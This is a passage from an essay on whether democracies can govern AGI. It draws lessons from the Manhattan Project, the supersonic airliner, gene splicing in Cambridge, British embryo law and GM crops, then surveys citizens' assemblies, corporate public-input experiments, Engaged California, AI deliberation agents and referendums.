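President Franklin Roosevelt decided to build the atomic bomb, and Congress paid for it, though most members did not know. At first, officials used money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1944 they asked the leaders of both chambers to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, who reports on Congress, said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. One senator was called an hour before the briefing and told not to tell even his own staff where he was going. Edmondson found no debate about the item in either chamber.

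Other members of Congress noticed the project because it employed 120,000 people and some of them talked. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. The government had by then spent $1.2 billion on it. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while. Senator Harry Truman had also asked questions, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

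Congress controlled the Manhattan Project's funding, but most members had never heard of the project and so couldn't refuse to fund it. The few who knew had to rely on the officials who wanted the money. There were good wartime reasons for secrecy, since Germany might have built the bomb first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the secrecy a "blessing in disguise" because it also let the people in charge make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. Aftergood (2014) describes the project as a template for secret programmes after the war, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

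Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 within a year of the public learning about the atomic bomb. The War Department had supported a bill that would have allowed military officers to run atomic energy, but many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against it. The Act instead gave control to five civilian commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A joint committee of Congress oversaw them. The Act also made the government the only legal owner of the material needed for a bomb.

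Civilian control still left voters with little influence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept most nuclear information secret, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb after a debate among a small group of officials and advisers. This fits Robert Dahl's conclusion that Americans had never really controlled nuclear policy. But in 1963, after scientists found fallout in milk and children's teeth, the Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's larger tests, so neither had to rely on trust. The treaty did not end the arms race, because both kept testing underground, but it shows that elected governments can restrain a technology even while they compete over it.

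### The airliner that Congress stopped paying for

In the 1960s the American government set out to build a supersonic airliner, and it paid about 90% of the cost of Boeing's prototypes. Opponents complained about the expense, the noise, and possible damage to the ozone layer. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023), the Senate voted to end the funding in December 1970, negotiators from the two chambers restored it, and the Senate then rejected their compromise. Congress kept the project going until March 1971, when each chamber voted again. The House removed the funds by 217 votes to 204 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*, 1971).

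| Date | Chamber | Vote | Effect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Senate | 52–41 | Removed the funds | Eno Center for Transportation |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 217–204 | Removed the funds | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 215–204 | Confirmed that decision | Voteview |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46–51 | Refused to restore the funds | Voteview |
| 12 May 1971 | House | 201–195 | Voted to resume funding | Voteview |
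| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 58–37 | Removed $85.3 million for the project | Voteview |

President Richard Nixon wanted the supersonic airliner. When the House reversed itself in May and approved funds for it, he congratulated the House, said Congress had taken an important first step for thousands of workers, and praised the country's willingness to "maintain technological leadership" (*Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, The American Presidency Project). He promised that production would not begin until the environmental concerns had been satisfied, but the Senate ended the project a week later.

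This is the clearest example of a legislature stopping a technology that a president wanted. Members knew what the project cost and had heard the arguments on both sides. The first House vote was close, and the funding would have survived it if seven members had switched sides.

However, Congress didn't forbid anyone to build a supersonic airliner, and Boeing could have continued with its own money but was unwilling to. Foreign competition did not change the outcome, although NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* described the aircraft as a rival to the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on, but only the British and French national airlines ever bought Concorde, so the United States lost little by dropping out.

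Congress can't stop AGI in the same way, because investors and customers pay for the companies' work.

### Gene splicing, from Asilomar to Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would give bacteria resistance that their species didn't already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange.

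The following February, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, based its June 1976 guidelines largely on these precautions.

Scientists made these decisions before legislators had taken much interest, and the timing was partly deliberate. According to *Trust in Science*, Berg later wrote that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that some remember Asilomar as responsible self-government and others as a needless disruption of research, while critics consider it an elite's attempt to avoid regulation. It may have been all of these. The scientists did stop work that could have advanced their careers, but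 they also decided which dangers to discuss and who would discuss them.

Elected officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a decision about recombinant DNA research away from scientists. Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and several of its biologists objected. After a local newspaper reported the dispute, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a review board.

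The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a board of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and it would be hard to find any without preconceived views. He had also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He appointed residents instead, including a nun, a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman and an infectious disease doctor.

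The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day (2026). It unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance in 1977, and even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for it, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported. The ordinance prohibited experiments that needed the highest level of containment. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that it stopped him from doing work the NIH allowed.

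The council could act without a new national law because Massachusetts cities already had the power to prevent threats to public health. The board assessed only whether the experiments were safe enough for the people living nearby. It considered "philosophical issues", such as whether people ought to alter genes at all, outside its remit, according to Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. This narrow focus made agreement easier, but it also meant that nobody asked the residents whether they wanted genetic engineering.

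Cambridge's rules became more important when companies arrived, because the NIH guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money and Congress never extended them to private firms. Robin Wolfe Scheffler, a historian at MIT, found that companies in the Boston area came to prefer Cambridge's strict rules to the uncertainty elsewhere. Biogen, one of the first, wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive said that in Cambridge the battle had already "been fought". The company accepted inspections, fees and health monitoring but opposed a yearly review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a site that the city might then close. A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and left after some 200 alarmed residents came to a meeting.

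About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, so public control evidently did not drive the industry away. But Biogen had a strong reason to be near two particular universities. Companies can put data centres almost anywhere with enough electricity, so any one city has much less power over them.

### Embryos and cloning in Britain

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos outside the body, and some of those left over from treatment were useful for research. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should allow. The committee heard from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public (Cavaliere, 2017, *A 14-day limit for bioethics*).

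Some people thought an embryo deserved the same protection as a child, while others thought it was a cluster of cells. The committee looked for a rule that a divided society could accept, without trying to decide who was right. In 1984 it recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, had suggested the limit because that is roughly when the primitive streak appears, the first trace of the brain and spinal cord. After that point an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed the research altogether and refused to endorse this part of the report.

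Parliament took another six years to legislate. In April 1990 the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, told the House of Commons that there was "no law on the subject". Researchers could legally try to clone people or create human-animal hybrids, and only voluntary guidelines discouraged them. The government took no position and let its members vote according to their consciences. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that MPs rejected amendments that would have made embryo research illegal, then approved the clause that allowed it under licence by 362 votes to 189.

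Britain's decision to permit embryo research comes closer than any of the other cases to the consent that Lazar and Pascal want for AGI. Elected representatives had a realistic chance to ban the research, understood the main arguments, and chose to permit it on conditions. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created an authority to license each project and made it a crime to keep an embryo for longer than 14 days.

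But the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists at first, because they could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days. In 2016 they reached 12 or 13 days, and the limit began to obstruct research. The licensing authority, the HFEA, has since recommended extending it. If Parliament agrees, the 14-day limit will have lasted mainly while it was easy to obey. Still, scientists have had to ask permission to extend it, which they would not have needed under a voluntary code.

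Cloning tested whether the 1990 Act could cover a new technique. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. In December 2000 MPs voted to allow embryo research for more purposes, which let scientists create cloned embryos for research, according to The Christian Institute's *Human Cloning vote*. In November 2001 a court ruled that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos because they did not result from fertilisation. Less than three weeks later, Parliament banned the cloning of babies. The Act's definition had become obsolete, as a definition of AGI might, but legislators mostly agreed and could fix the problem quickly.

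The United States has no federal ban on human cloning. The House voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but neither bill passed the Senate. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. Kheriaty opposes such research in *On Embryo-Destructive Research* but acknowledges that scientists could still use private or state funds for it.

Nobody has credibly reported cloning a person in either country, with or without a national ban. Laws probably weren't the only reason. Dolly was the one success from 277 attempts, so trying the same with people would have been extremely dangerous, and few people wanted a clone. Lazar and Pascal are right that societies have held back from human cloning, but this is weaker evidence that they could hold back from a technology that customers want and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on.

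### Britain's debate about genetically modified crops

By 2003 British ministers had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Many shoppers distrusted GM crops, and supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own products. The government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran that summer alongside official reviews of the science and the economics. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. Over half of respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

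The people who replied to the questionnaires had chosen to take part, and many already had strong opinions. In a survey of a representative sample, about 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Both results showed more opposition than support, but a minister could reasonably read the survey as a request for caution and the questionnaires as a demand for a ban. The organisers also had little time and money, and the debate ended before scientists published the results of large field trials.

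In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would judge each GM crop separately. She opposed growing the beet and oilseed rape in the trials, because the way farmers managed them had harmed wildlife, and approved one kind of maize on strict conditions. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers did not grow GM crops commercially in the years that followed.

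Most participants therefore got roughly what they wanted, but it is hard to show that the debate was the reason. The government refused the ban they had asked for. It rejected two crops because of the field trials, and Bayer withdrew the third. The debate may have led ministers to set stricter conditions, and it confirmed to companies that few British shoppers would buy the crops. Parliament had little part in the decision. Ministers used their existing legal power to approve or refuse each crop, and MPs could question them afterwards.

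### Where AGI fits

The table compares the five technologies with AGI on six features that could make public control easier or harder. The entries describe the period when governments were making the main decisions.

| Technology | Secrecy | Number of actors | Cost of stopping | Visibility of harm | Commercial stakes | Foreign rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Almost total until August 1945 | One government project | Possible defeat, if Germany succeeded | Hidden at first; obvious after Hiroshima | Very small | Intense |
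| Supersonic airliner | Low | One main manufacturer, with public funding | Thousands of jobs | Noise was easy to imagine; damage to ozone was uncertain | Moderate | Moderate |
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Two universities in Cambridge, many elsewhere | Delayed research | Hypothetical | Small in 1976, large later | Weak |
| Embryo research and cloning | Low | A small number of clinics and laboratories | Slower progress on infertility and disease | Mostly a moral objection | Small | Weak |
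| GM crops in Britain | Low | A few seed companies | Small, since farmers had other crops | Measured in field trials | Moderate | Weak, but with pressure from exporters |
| AGI | Products are public; unreleased models are mostly secret | About five American companies, and Chinese rivals | Investors' losses, delayed medicines, perhaps the American lead | Some incidents are public; the worst harms are hypothetical | Very large | Intense |

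Of the five precedents, nuclear weapons most resemble AGI. Officials in both cases feared that a hostile country would develop the technology first, and nuclear weapons are the only precedent in which a mistake could have killed a large share of humanity. Elected bodies also had less control over nuclear weapons than over the other four technologies. If the two cases are similar enough, democracies should expect to regulate AGI only after a few people have made the most important decisions.

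However, AGI differs from the bomb in two major ways. In 1944 almost nobody in Congress could object to the bomb because almost nobody knew about it, whereas AI companies announce that they are trying to build AGI. Congress knows too little about unreleased models, but it still has more information than Engel ever got. The second difference is that AGI is harder to control, because private companies own the AGI projects and have far larger commercial stakes than in any of the five cases. The government owned the bomb project and could have closed it by order.

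The response to AI so far looks more like the early response to gene splicing. In both cases, experts raised the alarm about their own work, disagreed about the danger and wrote voluntary rules, so the public had to trust people with an interest in continuing. Cambridge, Massachusetts, changed that by requiring permission for gene-splicing research, and Britain did the same for embryo research. A licence is probably a better model for AGI than Congress's vote to stop funding a supersonic airliner, because Congress can't withdraw money it doesn't provide. But neither Cambridge nor Britain had to worry that a rival power would gain a military advantage while its own scientists waited.

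### Five cases and hindsight

Representative democracies can govern some transformative technologies. Elected bodies limited or stopped several in this list, sometimes against the wishes of a president or of eminent scientists. But five cases are too few to show which conditions made that possible. For example, secrecy and intense rivalry occurred together only in the case of the bomb, so we can't tell from these cases which did more to keep Congress out.

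Some of these technologies may not have been transformative. Supersonic airliners never changed the economy or most people's lives, and Britain imported GM animal feed while its farmers kept growing non-GM crops. These technologies might have mattered more if governments had encouraged them, or governments might have been able to restrain them because they were never going to matter much. Only nuclear weapons had clearly met the definition of a transformative technology when politicians made the main decisions about them, and they are the least encouraging case for democratic accountability.

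People also remember these episodes because there was a dispute, and technologies that never got a legislative hearing are easier to overlook. Cars and social media changed daily life more than Concorde did, and no legislature voted on whether to have them before they spread. Elected bodies would probably look much less active in a list that included every such technology, though some of those technologies may not have needed a vote.

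Hindsight also affects how the decisions look. Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health disaster, so the Cambridge board seems sensible and Vellucci's fears of a monster crawling out of the laboratory seem silly. If a serious accident had happened, people might now say the board was reckless to let the work continue. Its members had to decide without knowing how the research would turn out, as legislators do with AGI.

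The most serious problem with applying these successes to AI is that demand for the earlier technologies was weak. Boeing wouldn't pay for its own airliner, British supermarkets didn't want GM food, and hardly anyone wanted to clone a child. More than a billion people already use AI. Public opposition to superintelligence might outweigh that demand, but none of these five cases involved a democracy giving up a product that so many people already used.

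## Citizens' assemblies and other ways to give the public a say

People who use AI every day may still want limits on what companies build next. Elections are a poor way to find out whether they do, because a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once. Some governments and AI companies have therefore asked the public directly.

The public has control over a decision if decision-makers must follow its answer, and has only input if they may ignore it. Input can matter a lot, but only if someone with power is willing to act on it. The board of residents that studied gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could only give advice, which the city council then chose to turn into law.

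### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group, chosen by lot to be representative, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Aviv Ovadya's *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) describes assemblies of 40 to 800 people, who often spend 40 hours or more on one question.

Whoever writes a citizens' assembly's remit, the question its members must answer, has a lot of influence over what they can recommend. Suppose Congress convened an assembly to consider how safe a model should be before a company publishes its weights. If the remit covered only which tests to require, members could not recommend a ban on publishing weights.

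Organisers then choose the members. They might write to 20,000 random households, get 1,000 volunteers, and draw 100 of them by lot so that the group matches the country in age, sex, region and education. They pay members and help with childcare so people with little money or time can take part. The draw can correct for an excess of graduates among the volunteers, but not for traits nobody measured, such as a strong interest in AI.

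Members read briefing papers and question experts, companies and campaigners. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who try to stop the most confident people from doing all the talking. They then draft recommendations and vote on them.

An assembly of 100 randomly chosen people can reliably reflect a clear public majority, but not a narrow one. If 60% of the public would favour a rule after hearing the evidence, about 97% of such groups would have a majority for it. If only 52% would favour it, about three in ten groups would have a majority against it. An assembly should therefore publish the size of each vote, and a government should be wary of acting on a close one.

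Finally, the government or company responds, which determines whether participants have some control over the outcome or only give input. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of France's climate convention, an assembly of 150 people, but he then dropped or weakened many of them. British Columbia's assembly couldn't change the law itself, but it could decide what the public voted on, because the government had promised in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system it recommended. In 2005 nearly 58% of voters backed the assembly's choice, just short of the 60% that the government required.

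### The Democracy Levels

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) set out six levels for how much power an organisation has passed to a democratic process. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine. The table applies the levels to a company's rule on how much risk it will accept when it releases a model.

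| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company sets the risk limit alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, and the company interprets it as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly writes the limit, which applies unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the assembly's limit if that is feasible and legal |
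| L4 | Starts automatically | An assembly with binding powers meets whenever a new model passes a certain threshold |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

A higher level isn't always better, since an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision made by uninformed or unrepresentative people. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms, which puts it at L4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public.

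They also ask whether an organisation can legally bind itself. A company could withdraw a promise to obey an assembly, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, so levels L3 and above probably need a contract or statute to be reliable.

The framework leaves open which decisions should move up the levels. But Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for moving a decision up is stronger when outsiders can't easily opt out of its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify consulting people. They give the safety threshold for releasing a more capable model as an example. They don't want to leave all of this to governments, because companies know more about their models and can act faster.

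### What AI companies have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. The group roughly matched the country in age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's. The researchers merged duplicates, edited the results into a "public constitution" and trained a research model on it. They compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

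According to Gilad Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the two sets of principles overlapped by roughly 50%. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri, a law professor, concludes that public input can make a model better in some respects. However, the experiment compared only two constitutions. A company might have got a less biased model by adding more principles about impartiality, without consulting the public.

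Anthropic kept the final say. Ovadya and colleagues note that it used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. In January 2026 it published a 79-page constitution for Claude that doesn't mention the experiment. Abiri praises the document's openness but says publishing it doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. Ovadya and colleagues place the experiment at about L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and decide whether to accept them.

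Unlike Anthropic's exercise, Meta's Community Forums brought people together to talk. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised small online groups in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Topics included how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. After the 2023 forum, Meta reported that most participants would accept chatbots that seemed human or drew on past conversations, as long as users knew about it. Meta decided what to do with these views, so the forums were also L1.

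OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of collecting public input. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do.

Garrison Lovely has compared Anthropic's 2023 exercise to market research, and the description fits the interviews even better, because they asked existing customers about a product. A company could reply that market research often helps the public. If it learns that disabled people find its chatbot hard to use, it can fix that without giving up any power. The comparison would be unfair if a company let participants choose the questions or committed in advance to act on their answers. Neither Anthropic's experiment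 nor Meta's forums did either, and neither asked whether the company should build AGI.

### Engaged California

California's government runs a public consultation programme called Engaged California, which it first used after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened it to every resident, with a questionnaire on how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do about it. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state then held online discussions in small groups with facilitators, inviting people who had taken part in the first phase (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you*). Over 2,700 people took part in all, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*.

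The state published the results in October. People most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The questionnaire was about work, but none of these themes is specifically about jobs. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that one participant wanted models tested for bias before release, and another wanted to make companies "open up their black box".

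The governor, the agencies and the legislature kept the final say. An executive order of 21 May directs agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable" (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). This is a firmer commitment than any Anthropic or Meta made, but officials will judge what is practicable. A new state law is meant to make the programme last, according to Harvard's Ash Center.

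Engaged California wasn't a citizens' assembly in the strict sense, because its participants volunteered instead of being drawn by lot from the whole population. As in Britain's debate on GM crops, they may not have been typical of the public. The themes are also broad. Someone who wants companies to pay for any harm their models cause and someone who only wants to punish fraud can both support "accountability", so a legislator would learn little about which bill to write.

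### AI agents that speak for people

Few people will ever sit in an assembly, but AI might let more of the public contribute. Some governments already use it to translate and sort comments. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026).

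Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, went further and let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three methods, on different topics:

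- The participant argued directly with four AI agents, which played other members of the public.
- An agent interviewed the participant and then argued with the other agents in the participant's place.
- A single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for arguing directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. They also changed their own budgets slightly more when they argued directly. None of them deliberated with other people, so the study doesn't compare agents with a real assembly. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans.

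In nearly 6,000 further discussions, the researchers used simulated people to test what made an agent influential. An agent pulled the final budget towards its own side if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Speaking later also helped, and agents based on Claude had more influence than those based on four rival models. In a real consultation, people who knew how to instruct an agent could therefore get more of what they wanted than people who didn't. Limits on how often each agent may speak might reduce the advantage, but nobody has tested them.

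An AI model wrote each final budget, and no government or company had to follow it. The method might help when a company won't make test results public, because agents could examine them instead. But people would then have to trust the agents' judgement of evidence they couldn't see.

Landemore proposes a faster and much larger process, using the major chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and to draft a global constitution for AI within months. National assemblies, referendums and slower discussions among people would then correct the draft. She acknowledges that the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 of them with surveys in 88 countries and found that their values were often more extreme than the average person's. The constitution would have no legal force, though she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal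 Declaration of Human Rights did.

### Lafont's objection to small assemblies

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting even a well-run assembly decide for everyone. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she argues that by the end members no longer resemble the public, because they have spent weeks learning things that other people haven't. If their conclusions are binding, everyone else must obey without knowing whether the reasons would have convinced them, which Lafont calls blind deference.

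Suppose 70% of the public wants to ban superintelligence, but after hearing the evidence, 60% of a citizens' assembly prefers a licensing system. Supporters of such assemblies would say this one has shown what the public would think if it had time to consider the evidence. Lafont would answer that most people still want a ban, and that somebody has to persuade them before overruling them.

People already defer to legislators whose bills they haven't read, but they can vote those legislators out, and rival parties have reasons to criticise one another's bills in public. Voters can't remove the members of a citizens' assembly, who are picked by lot.

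Ovadya suggests that television and newspapers should cover members as they learn, so that other people can follow the reasoning. A public vote answers Lafont's objection more fully, because voters can reject the assembly's advice and so don't have to defer to it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the necessary change to the constitution.

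Lafont supports assemblies that advise the public or challenge officials. Her objection therefore applies mainly to L3 and above, whereas AI companies have so far tried only L1 with representative groups.

### Input without leverage

Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, worries that consultations give people too little power. In *AI + Democracy*, she says that democracy should reconcile people's values, gather information and constrain concentrated power. She thinks public input helps with values and information. Her organisation consulted people in 70 countries about relationships between humans and AI, and found that more religious people were much more opposed to such relationships. A developer could use that finding to set different rules in different places.

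But Siddarth says input is "not that helpful for constraints on power", because the people who give it often have no leverage. Her organisation's projects were voluntary, so no one had to act on the results. Her criticism is especially credible because she has spent years running such consultations.

A published recommendation can create a little leverage. Ovadya and colleagues argue that a democratic process can expose the difference between what the public wants and what a powerful organisation does, which journalists and political opponents can use to put pressure on the organisation. This works only if enough people notice. A government could create more leverage by requiring companies to meet an assembly's standards to get a licence, or by refusing to buy AI from companies that don't meet them.

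### A referendum on superintelligence

A referendum would let everyone take part, and if a law made the result binding, the public would have control. The United States has never held a national referendum, and its constitution doesn't provide for one, though Congress could perhaps organise an advisory one. Voters in California and some other states can pass state laws themselves, and the British Parliament can call a national referendum on almost anything.

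Voters could reasonably decide questions such as whether the law should prohibit companies from building superintelligence until Parliament has approved safety rules, or whether publishing a dangerous model's weights should require permission. Both questions are mostly about how much risk people will accept. But a vote can't establish whether a particular model is dangerous or stop developers in another country.

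The wording of a referendum would matter a great deal. Under the definition in President Trump's September order, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would include email spam filters. The choice of options would matter too. Suppose 40% of voters want a ban, 35% want licences and 25% want no new rules. A referendum on a ban could fail by 60% to 40%, and the companies could say the public had rejected control. A referendum on licences could pass with 75%, because people who wanted a ban would probably prefer licences to no new rules.

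A simple answer from voters would also leave most of the details to legislators. In 2016 about 52% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and Parliament then argued for more than three years about how to do it. After a vote to ban superintelligence, somebody would still have to define the threshold, decide which research to allow and set the penalties.

AI could make the campaign worse. The political scientist David Altman, in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives much cheaper, since it can draft a law in seconds, find likely supporters and write a different message for each voter. People would then hear arguments in private, where nobody else could answer them. He proposes a compulsory period of public debate after an initiative qualifies and before the vote. Governments can also misuse referendums. In 2025 Hungary's government organised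 a non-binding vote on Ukraine's EU membership within weeks and used it to support a position it already held.

An assembly could improve a referendum by writing the question or explaining the choice to voters. In Oregon, small panels of randomly chosen citizens have studied ballot measures and written a page for the official voters' guide with the main facts and the best arguments on each side. Voters who read the page learn what people like them thought after several days of study.

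### How an assembly could advise a legislature

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using assemblies to state society's values and to judge afterwards whether institutions respected them. It advises against using them to diagnose technical failures, which requires speed, specialists and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would have to act, but within limits an assembly had helped set in advance. For example, an assembly could recommend how long an agency may block a model before legislators have to vote on it.

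In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens drawn by lot chooses topics, and a separate citizens' assembly deliberates on each. The parliament must then discuss the assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. Legislators still make the law, but the citizens act as a forum in Bovens's sense.

Congress could similarly ask an assembly which AI risks should require permission in advance, let it request evidence from companies, and require both chambers to hold a recorded vote on its main recommendations within 90 days. Members could still vote no, but leaders would find it harder to avoid a vote by never scheduling one. Either chamber could later change its rules to escape this duty, though it would have to do so in public.

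A close link to the legislature would also answer a complaint in *Why democracy needs bureaucracy*, by a democracy.community columnist who advises Engaged California. The columnist finds citizens' assemblies "underwhelming" because organisers design them like laboratory experiments and keep them too far from real government. However, closer contact would give companies more reason to lobby assembly members. Members don't need campaign donations, but they never face voters, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to elected officials.

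An American assembly would still leave out the rest of the world. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global one, independent of governments and AI companies. They argue that inspection alone won't give rivals enough trust to slow down together, and that the rivals also need a witness all sides believe. The Chinese government probably wouldn't accept a witness it couldn't control. Ovadya is more hopeful, because parts of China have held such deliberations, but he expects the government to insist on controlling how Chinese media report them.

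Assemblies are also slow. If one took six months from the first invitation to the final vote, AI time horizons would grow about threefold in that time, according to METR's latest estimate. The assembly's advice on a particular model would probably be out of date by then, though its advice on how much risk people are willing to bear might still apply.
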